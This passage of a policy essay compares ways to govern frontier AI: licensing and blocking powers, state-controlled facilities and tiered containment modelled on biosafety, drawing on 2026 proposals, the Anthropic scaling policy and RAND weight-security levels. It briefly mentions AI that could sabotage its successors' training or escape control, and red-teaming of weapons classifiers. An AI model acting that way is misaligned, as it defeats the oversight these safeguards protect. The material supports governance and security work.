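*Withdrawal.* Like FSAP, an AI regulator could suspend all or part of a permission. If the model ran on the company's own servers, the company could switch it off within hours, but would still have to guard the weights or delete them. If the company had released the weights openly, withdrawing the licence would achieve very little, so permission for an open release would be the regulator's last real decision about that model.

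### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving the US government legal power to "block or deter" releases that carry a serious risk of catastrophe. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test the models, publish risk reports, hire independent evaluators and protect their whole development environment. Amodei wrote that month that the release of models that fall short of high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

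By November, Amodei had extended the proposal to cover development. A company at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model and could block a training run as well as a release.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was ready to regulate it. Companies would then need a charter from the department, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

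| Proposal | What a developer would need | Who decides | Stage | If officials do not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | A licence, for the highest-risk work only | A regulator, not yet chosen | Deployment, possibly also development | The work may not start |
| Salvador (2024) | Approval based on tests | A regulator | Before large-scale training and before deployment | The work may not start |
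| Anthropic (June 2026) | Tests, risk reports, outside review, a security programme | The federal government | Deployment | The release goes ahead |
| Amodei (November 2026) | Risk assessments, outside tests, resident evaluators, a waiting period | Government agencies, with licensed testers | Training, internal use and deployment | The work goes ahead after any required tests and wait |
| Sanders–Casar bill (September 2026) | A charter, and a model without forbidden traits | A Department of Artificial Intelligence | Development and deployment | The pause continues |

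The last column separates a true licence from a power to block. Parekh describes Amodei's plan as "something close to a license to train", and the two might differ little in practice if the agency were well staffed and alert. The difference would be large if the agency were overworked, because it would let dangerous runs through under a power to block and hold up safe ones under a licence. The better choice depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm delay does, and the two sides disagree greatly about both. One possible compromise, based on the FDA's rules, is a short period for objections before training and positive approval before release.

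Amodei also wants a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. If each new model had to wait that long, there could be only about four to six rounds a year, however fast the models became at research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which would allow up to 26. Progress would continue during the wait because staff and older models could still do research. Amodei's plan includes resident evaluators partly because the rule covers work inside the company, where outsiders would find a breach almost impossible to see.

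In September Amodei had suggested slowing frontier AI development by either capping the compute that companies spend on making models more capable or blocking models that reach certain abilities without matching safety and security. He now prefers the second option, according to Parekh, because it rewards companies for making their models safer. He also opposes a general pause, which he thinks would be infeasible and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Leaders of OpenAI published an essay on the same day calling for shared limits on AI's capabilities, but they did not propose government enforcement.

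Accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill differ on what its permits would cover. Stan, citing the sponsors' section-by-section summary, reports that any company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, also describes a requirement for permission to work on it. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, mentions only federal approval before deployment. The broader reading seems more likely because it fits the sponsors' summary and the bill's pause on development. Accounts also differ on the threshold for "advanced" AI. Stan puts it at 10^25 operations, while Wilkins reports that the head of the new department could define "advanced" and adjust the definition over time. Both could be right if the bill's number is only a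 starting point.

The bill's ban may matter more than its permits. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar wrote before they introduced the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could disempower humanity. The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

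Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues persuasively that this would outlaw the leading companies' existing models. The bill's own sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. METR, the testing organisation, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If a charter could not excuse a forbidden trait, the companies that most needed one would have no legal frontier model to use it for. Supporters may regard that as the bill's purpose, but the bill would then ban frontier models and license only weaker ones.

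The bill's sponsors introduced it in a Republican Congress, where it had little chance of passing. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, though any bill would still need the president's signature. Casar thinks some Republicans might support a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and he has suggested starting with one.

### What US law allows

No existing federal statute clearly lets an agency license AI training. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and share their safety test results, but it did not let the government forbid the training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act also lets the president direct scarce materials to national defence, but using it to keep chips from a dangerous training run would stretch its purpose.

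Export controls are stronger. In June the administration used them to force two Anthropic models out of public access. They restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, including some transfers to foreign employees inside the United States, which could disrupt a company with an international staff. But a company that trains a model with American staff and keeps it on its own servers exports nothing. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it does not approve products in advance.

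An agency that tried to assemble a licensing system from such powers would probably lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance. Who may build frontier AI would almost certainly be such a question. Supporters of licensing can accept this objection because Congress could still create the system itself.

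The free-speech objection would apply even to a licensing law passed by Congress. American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which require the government's permission before someone speaks. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, and a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, challenged the rule. An appeals panel held in 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled. In 2001, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

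Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody writes weights by hand or learns much by reading them. Opponents of licensing can reply that a model's output is text, and that the amendment also protects the means of producing speech. They can cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

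A licensing law would be easiest to defend if it controlled dangerous functions and ignored opinions. A licence that depended on whether a model could break into a power grid would resemble the DVD case. Anderljung and colleagues also count highly persuasive disinformation among the dangerous abilities, but refusing a licence on that ground would be much harder to defend, because officials would be judging what the model might say. A licence for training may also be easier to defend than one for publishing weights, since training is further from communication.

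If a court did treat an AI licence as a restraint on speech, the government would have to meet conditions that defeat much of the licence's purpose. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision, prompt review by a judge, and proof from the censor that the film was unprotected. An AI licence is attractive mainly because it puts the burden of proof on the company instead. A power to block within a fixed period would fit the *Freedman* rules better, which is a legal reason to prefer Amodei's approach.

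The details of the Sanders–Casar bill raise other constitutional questions. The bill would give the new department complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure, according to Wilkins, but courts usually allow inspections without a warrant only in a few closely regulated industries. The bill also defines a precursor as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, according to Reason. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. The bill's list of six traits helps provide that notice, but developers could still reasonably disagree about what "greatly" accelerates research.

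To license AI development, Congress would have to define the work that needs permission, forbid it without a licence, and name the agency that decides. It would also have to set the grounds for refusal, a deadline for decisions, a way to challenge them in court, limits on inspections, and penalties. Smith suggests that the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new body could run the system. Congress would also have to decide whether the federal law overrides state laws. Anthropic wants state laws to stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strong.

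The US Congress could follow the model of the select agent law, which set out the duty to register and the criminal penalties in statute and left the list of pathogens and the technical requirements to agencies. A smaller first step would be to pass the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that would set up a federal testing programme partly to give legislators evidence for later regulation.

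## The case for moving dangerous AI work into state-controlled facilities

Under a licence, a dangerous model stays on the company's premises, and the company pays for security and decides how fast to work. Supporters of state-controlled facilities think this gives a business too much responsibility. They argue that some AI work should happen only in facilities a government controls, as research on live smallpox virus does. But they propose different kinds of facility, and phrases such as "nationalisation" and "a Manhattan Project for AI" obscure the differences between four separate proposals.

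A *supervised site* is a secure data centre that a government owns or guards and companies must use for their riskiest work. Each company keeps its own weights and staff, while officials decide who comes in and whether a finished model may leave. Rocket companies do something similar at Cape Canaveral, where they launch their own rockets from a military base under its safety rules, though they may also launch elsewhere.

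In a *national project*, the government commissions the most advanced models and employs or contracts the people who build them. An *international laboratory* builds such models on behalf of many countries, which agree to forbid the work everywhere else. Under *public ownership*, the state holds the companies' shares, but the laboratories, staff and products may stay as they are.

| Proposal | Who owns the weights | Who may enter | What stays legal outside | How results leave |
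|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised site | The company that trained the model | Vetted company staff and officials | Work below a set level of danger | Officials clear each model |
| National project | The government, unless its contracts leave them with companies | Staff with security clearances | Everything, unless Congress also bans private work | The government decides what to keep, share or sell |
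| International laboratory | A joint body of the member states | Vetted experts, mostly from member states | Smaller training runs and specialised systems | The laboratory checks results and shares them among members |
| Public ownership | The company or a public agency | Employees, as now | Everything | Customers buy or use the products |

Without a ban on outside work, neither a national project nor public ownership amounts to a state-controlled facility.

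### From the island to nationalisation

In a *Financial Times* essay, Hogarth (2023), a British technology investor with a small stake in Anthropic, described an "island" where experts trying to build what he called God-like AI would have to work. It would be a highly secure, air-gapped facility (one with no connection to outside networks). Attempts to build such AI anywhere else would be illegal, and a system could be sold "off-island" only once it was provably safe. Narrower AI tools would go through something like drug approval.

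Hogarth called this a thought experiment and did not say who would own the island's models. He wanted to take the profit motive out of the work, and cited Cern, the European particle physics laboratory, which governments run jointly. Cern shows that countries can share an expensive laboratory for decades, but it is no precedent for a ban, because no law stops anyone else from building a particle accelerator. The ban and the test for release are the hard parts of Hogarth's idea. Nobody knows how to prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so nothing might leave the island for a long time.

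Later that year, in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an institution based on a similar idea. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) A treaty would make the consortium the only body in the world allowed to train models using more than a set amount of compute. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse larger training runs and would check one another's enforcement. They would also track advanced chips and deny them to countries that did not join.

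Scientists inside the facility would work in separate compartments on isolated machines, after background checks and under continuing "lifestyle monitoring". Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison, and staff could not do similar work after leaving. The consortium would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them safe by design. If it succeeded, it would move slowly to stronger models, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for new ideas. It would first release scientific findings, such as new medical treatments, which all members would share after a safety check. Even safety research would need vetting, because a method that gets the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models much stronger.

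The plan suggests a limit of 10^24 operations, which was low even when it was proposed. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 20 times as much, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A thousand Nvidia H100s, then the leading AI chip, could reach the limit in about a month, so the ban would have affected many medium-sized companies as well as the largest ones. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the limit as better methods achieve more with the same compute, which would extend the ban to still smaller organisations. They leave political feasibility aside, though they think national bans in the United States and a few other countries could come before a treaty.

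U.S. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal raised the possibility of a state takeover in September 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, whose laboratories design America's nuclear weapons, but would not itself nationalise anything. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no pass mark, however, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every test.

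One of the programme's tasks would be to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the energy secretary would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements and ways to monitor AI hardware. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill therefore treats a takeover as a contingency plan, which officials should prepare using test results. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

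In 2026, some form of public ownership appealed to people who disagree on most other things. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mused that it might be better if AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

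That month Senator Sanders introduced a bill to move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. The bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). A seven-member commission would use the public's votes to block harmful decisions, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress. Shareholders elect directors but do not normally approve training runs, so the commission would have to work mainly through company boards.

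In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) would have the government take over the two companies only after they fail. The companies' research would then move to something like a national laboratory, and their data centres would become public utilities. Schneier and Sanders want the resulting models to be open and responsive to the public, and they assume that other private laboratories may continue. Their plan is about who benefits from AI and would do very little to contain dangerous development.

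The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to seize the AI companies now and pay their owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls this a question of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act. Existing law does not support such a seizure. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Act's power to requisition property lapsed the following year. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay just compensation. If a half share in the largest AI companies is worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates, taking full ownership would cost $14 trillion. Sanders's bill describes its transfer of stock as a tax, which may be an attempt to avoid paying compensation, and the owners would certainly challenge it.

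### What a state site could add to a licence

A company is likely to spend too little on guarding its weights, since most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Even a company that spent more could not run spies to learn who is planning to attack it, or search intelligence files before hiring an engineer. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies may need help from their government's security agencies to reach the highest levels, which are meant to withstand attacks by states.

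The security argument supports state protection more clearly than it supports a state monopoly. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that weighs centralised development against several competing projects, accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from. But a single project would also be a more tempting target and might attract serious attacks sooner. The government could instead provide strong security at several companies' sites, or require it.

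A monopoly does more to prevent racing than a supervised site shared by several companies, which would still race there if officials did not also set the pace. A company that spends an extra three months on tests may lose customers to one that does not, and each can reason that its own restraint would change little. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes the MAGIC consortium, argues that a worldwide cap on compute would let the consortium do its research without getting caught in a race.

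Sanders's fund might restrain racing better than a supervised site, because an owner of half of every large competitor gains little when one beats another. But a 5 percent annual dividend from the fund would come to $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American, and voters might resent a commission that slowed the companies down. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, suggest that the companies would give up stock because they believe the government would then favour them to protect its investment.

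Hogarth's original complaint was that a few private companies, which nobody had elected, were making decisions that could affect every life on Earth. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the head of an AI company, who can release a dangerous model, to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. It cites polling that shows most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. A public AI body would at least answer to courts, auditors and legislators. But a national project could put frontier models under the same president, and Gibbons's comparison would then be an argument against it. Secrecy would also limit accountability, because voters cannot judge work they are not allowed to know about, and the consortium would threaten to imprison staff who talked.

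The case for having fewer sites to watch is old. In 1946 a committee advising the US State Department concluded that inspectors alone could not keep national nuclear programmes peaceful, because the same plants could make material for power stations or bombs. It proposed that an international authority own all the dangerous plants, so that inspectors could treat any plant owned by anyone else as a violation, whatever its purpose. The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union rejected it.

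The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI. An inspector enforcing the consortium's ban would only have to show that a training run was taking place and exceeded the limit, whereas an inspector enforcing a licence has to judge whether the run is safe. However, someone would still have to search data centres around the world for secret runs, so a ban reduces the number of sites that need guarding much more than the number that need monitoring.

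### The Manhattan Project

Both people who want to speed up AI development and people who want to restrain it cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a model. Gibbons recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. The commission wanted the government to fund leading companies through long contracts and did not propose to stop private work. Hausenloy and colleagues, who favor restraint, cite the project because some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak and its purpose stayed secret.

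The Manhattan Project is a poor example of restraint. It began out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. According to an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, the bomb was originally meant as a deterrent. Secrecy hid the change of purpose, while the cost rose to $2 billion, five times the first estimate. In late 1944 Allied investigators found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed, and in August 1945 the United States used the bomb on Japan. A national AI project founded to beat China could be just as hard to stop if the original reason for it disappeared.

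The Manhattan Project's secrecy is also a mixed precedent. Vice President Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. By then Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, were passing information to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was a close copy of an American one.

A government would also start from a different position today than in 1942, when there was no bomb industry to take over. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that AI's leading developers, intellectual property and investment are in private hands, and thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology. Even official projects now depend on companies. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in 2025, combines the Energy Department's resources with those of technology firms. An opinion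 article in the South China Morning Post describes the state as the owner of the Manhattan Project but only a tenant in the Genesis Mission.

The bomb also had only one customer, whereas Lawfare expects AGI to be a general-purpose technology and criticises the idea of it as a "wonder weapon". If Lawfare is right, a facility that rarely released its work would impose costs on the whole economy, a problem the wartime project did not face.

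The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a closer precedent for a state-controlled facility. It made a civilian commission the owner of the country's fissile material and of almost all the plants that could produce it. Companies worked for the commission as contractors, but they could not run their own reactors until 1954, when Congress allowed it under licence. The law kept the bomb out of private hands but did not restrain the government. Making bombs was the commission's main business, and the American stockpile grew from about ten in 1946 to well over a thousand in 1954.

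### One project or several

A single American project would have no domestic rival to race against or to keep it in check. Forethought considers the question very uncertain, but tentatively concludes that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

If one project replaced the present companies, it would control more chips and talent than any of them does now. Fewer outsiders would have both the skill to detect misconduct and a reason to expose it. Without competitors, the project would have less need to sell its best models, so the rest of society would have to use weaker ones. The project and the government would also work more closely together and become less independent of each other. In the worst case, a small group inside the project could secretly train the only frontier model to be loyal to them and use it to seize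 power.

Forethought also thinks that ending the race between US companies would help less than supporters of a single project expect. Regulation could slow several companies at once, and companies sometimes compete to look safer than their rivals. A single project could either lengthen or shorten the US lead over China. The United States might gain a longer lead by pooling its chips, giving it time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy could use up that lead, and China might pool its own chips or try harder to steal the weights. The project's leaders would also find a pause hard to defend if they had promised to beat China.

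Critics of the note reply that every additional project adds another chance of disaster. If four independent projects each had a 5 percent chance of building a system that escaped control with catastrophic results, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 19 percent. That calculation exaggerates the benefit of merging them, because projects that use similar methods probably share the same flaws, and one big project might train as many models as four smaller ones. Still, the critics are right that the number of developers matters. Some also favour a central project because they expect it to be much slower, whereas the commission on China wanted one in order to go faster.

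The choice depends partly on which disaster seems more likely. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its developers did not intend, below 10 percent. They say many others give higher estimates. They accept that their conclusion could be wrong if the danger of an AI takeover, or of world-ending technologies spreading, outweighs the danger of concentrated power.

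Careful design could reduce the power of a single project. Forethought suggests limiting it to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and requiring it to share near-frontier models with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. But if the companies received the weights, there would be more copies to guard, weakening the security that justified the project. Forethought also asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

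An international laboratory would divide control among governments. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores that option. In an accompanying note with a plain-English draft treaty, Forethought tentatively judges such a project feasible and desirable. Belfield would begin with a pilot project between the United States, its allies and companies, then bring in the remaining projects and seek agreements with adversaries. The host country could defeat shared ownership by seizing the building, so Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral location and mention Singapore.

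A supervised site with several competing companies looks like a better compromise for a single country. It could give the companies state protection while keeping rivals who have the expertise to criticise one another's models. The government would still need a separate rule to slow the race. Officials who controlled access to the site could also favour one company or shut out a critic, so the companies would need a right to challenge them in court.

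## The case for containment levels that rise with the danger

Tiered containment gives a government less to do than licensing or state-controlled facilities do. The government mainly sets the requirements for each level and checks that developers meet them, whereas a licensing office has to judge every application and a state-controlled facility has to house every dangerous project.

Most AI work would stay on the lowest level. A student training a small translation model would never deal with an official, while the heavy costs would fall on the few companies whose models could do serious harm. Those companies would also know the requirements before they began. A secure building or a specially designed chip takes years to obtain, so a company that learned what it needed only after training a dangerous model would have to leave the model idle or run it without proper protection.

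Containment levels that rise with the danger can also change what developers choose to build. If any model that could help design a virus needed expensive security, a company might leave the relevant research papers out of its training data. People who disagree about the risks of AI can sometimes agree on such levels, because the upper ones cost little unless models become dangerous enough to require them.

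### The recombinant DNA rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause the riskiest work with such "recombinant" DNA. About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide how the work could resume.

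Scientists could only guess at the danger of recombinant DNA experiments, so they proposed stricter containment for those that looked riskier. NIH, which funded much of the research, turned the idea into detailed rules in 1976, with two scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, much like today's BSL-4. Biological containment depended on the bacterium. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which survives poorly in the gut. An EK2 strain had to be so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. For EK3, further tests, including some in animals, had to confirm that weakness.

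Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, developed the first EK2 strain, which NIH certified in late 1976. The strain could not build its cell walls without a chemical that is scarce in the gut, and bile killed it. Strong biological containment could partly replace strong physical containment. Work with random fragments of monkey or human DNA, for instance, needed either P4 with an EK2 strain or P3 with an EK3 strain. NIH banned a few experiments regardless of containment level, such as making the deadliest toxins in bacteria.

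The upper levels were a burden on researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to borrow a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a military research site in England, where contamination with rat DNA ruined the experiment. Scientists working with Genentech, then a very young company, succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals. The rules treated synthetic DNA more leniently than DNA from human cells.

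Meanwhile, NIH scientists tested whether the fears behind the rules were justified by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less likely than the virus itself to infect the mice. Other studies suggested that the laboratory strain could not easily become dangerous. NIH began to relax the rules in 1979, after public notice and advice from a committee, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

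This history is encouraging for supporters of a ladder, because research continued under uncertainty and the rules became lighter as scientists learned more. But the evidence happened to be reassuring, so nobody found out whether scientists would have accepted stricter rules if it had been alarming, and the evidence about frontier AI has become more alarming since 2023. NIH could also enforce its rules only on institutions it funded, although companies generally followed them voluntarily.

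### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic brought the idea to AI in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no serious danger, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but gave little help that a search engine could not. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model. It also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

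A model's test results determine which level applies. A model meets the main threshold for ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic harm. The reliability of these tests is a separate problem.

ASL-3 has a security standard to guard against theft and a deployment standard to guard against misuse by customers. Anthropic's published history of the policy (2026) describes the plans it made for both in 2024. Employees who needed the model weights would have to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a colleague's approval for temporary access. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders and sweep its premises for listening devices. To prevent misuse, separate AI models called classifiers would check requests and answers as they appeared. Other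 models would review conversations afterwards, and one that was cheap to run would pass anything suspicious to a better one.

Anthropic's containment levels have already affected a commercial release, though no law required this. The company activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the stricter level as a precaution. A laboratory should do the same with a microbe it does not yet understand. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights and used classifiers to block a narrow range of requests, mainly about biological weapons.

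Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. Under the previous version, ASL-3 did not have to stop highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. The new version extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and anyone compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a trick that defeated the public version's safeguards than through theft. That is plausible, but a thief could publish the stolen weights, which would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

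Other companies have similar tiered systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. A model with "High" ability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them during development too. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" and recommends a level of security for each.

### What remains of the levels in 2026

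Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the ASLs survive only as names for the safeguards on existing models. The company found that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid". It now sets out four thresholds and says what a developer should be able to argue once a model crosses each one:

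- A model that helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
- A model that can replace the scarce experts needed to invent new ones.
- A model with enough access and independence that it could plausibly sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors.
- A model that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams.

For each threshold, Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what the whole industry should do. At the threshold for automated research, it says every frontier developer should be able to argue strongly that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic's own plan is to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and test its models' behaviour. It does not promise to meet the industry standard alone,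 arguing that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Anthropic still promises to delay its work if it clearly leads the field with a model that can automate research and cannot yet show that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. The policy requires a risk report every three to six months and a list of public goals, which are not binding but which the company reports on. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways past its weapons classifiers, almost three months early.

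The new policy is more flexible but much less like a series of fixed levels. A laboratory that moves up to BSL-3 knows what kind of doors and ventilation to install, while a developer following Anthropic's recommendations has to write a convincing argument without knowing in advance what will convince people. That gives up some of the predictability that made levels attractive.

### RAND's five security levels

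RAND (2024), by contrast, covered only the theft of weights. It interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model and defined five security levels (SLs) by the attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard cloud security, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
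| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

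The limit on data at SL4 works because model weights are large. If a connection carries at most one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives the security team that long to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to help developers move from SL3 to SL4 in a similar way, by making a secret theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

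RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. An engineer can measure whether air flows into a BSL-3 laboratory, but no test can prove that a data centre would defeat an attack its designers have never seen. RAND's definition of SL5 is suitably cautious, requiring only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority operations by leading states.

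In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks it among the hardest problems in the field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varied across the industry and that some developers had made no public commitments about it.

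In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for SL5 with advice from security staff at frontier companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The requirements are meant to protect against an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The design keeps the weights in "enclaves" inside an isolated network, where the chips run only approved code.

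The weights would stay encrypted except inside the chips. This is the closest AI equivalent of Curtiss's weakened bacterium, since a copy that left the building without its keys would be useless. But commercial chips still lack some of the necessary features. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt whether companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, and whether a company could still train one model across several distant sites.

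Even SL5 would not protect everything worth stealing. In a short conversation, an employee can pass on some of the methods that make models better, and limits on data transfer speed would not prevent this. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) therefore proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting these methods.

### The two ladders compared

The table compares biosafety levels, as the select agent rules apply them, with Anthropic's policy, the AI ladder closest to them in origin.

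| Question | Biosafety levels | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the level? | The laboratory, using federal guidance, subject to federal inspectors | The company, using its own tests and judgement |
| What does the level depend on? | The microbe and the procedure | The model's abilities and, for some safeguards, who uses it |
| Who inspects? | Federal inspectors | The company's staff and outside reviewers it selects |
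| Who can change the rules? | The CDC and NIH, with some 200 outside contributors | The company's board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |

The two containment systems are most alike in how they assign levels, since in both the people doing the work make the first assessment. But a laboratory has much less freedom than an AI developer, because it starts from published guidance on known microbes and an inspector can reject its assessment.

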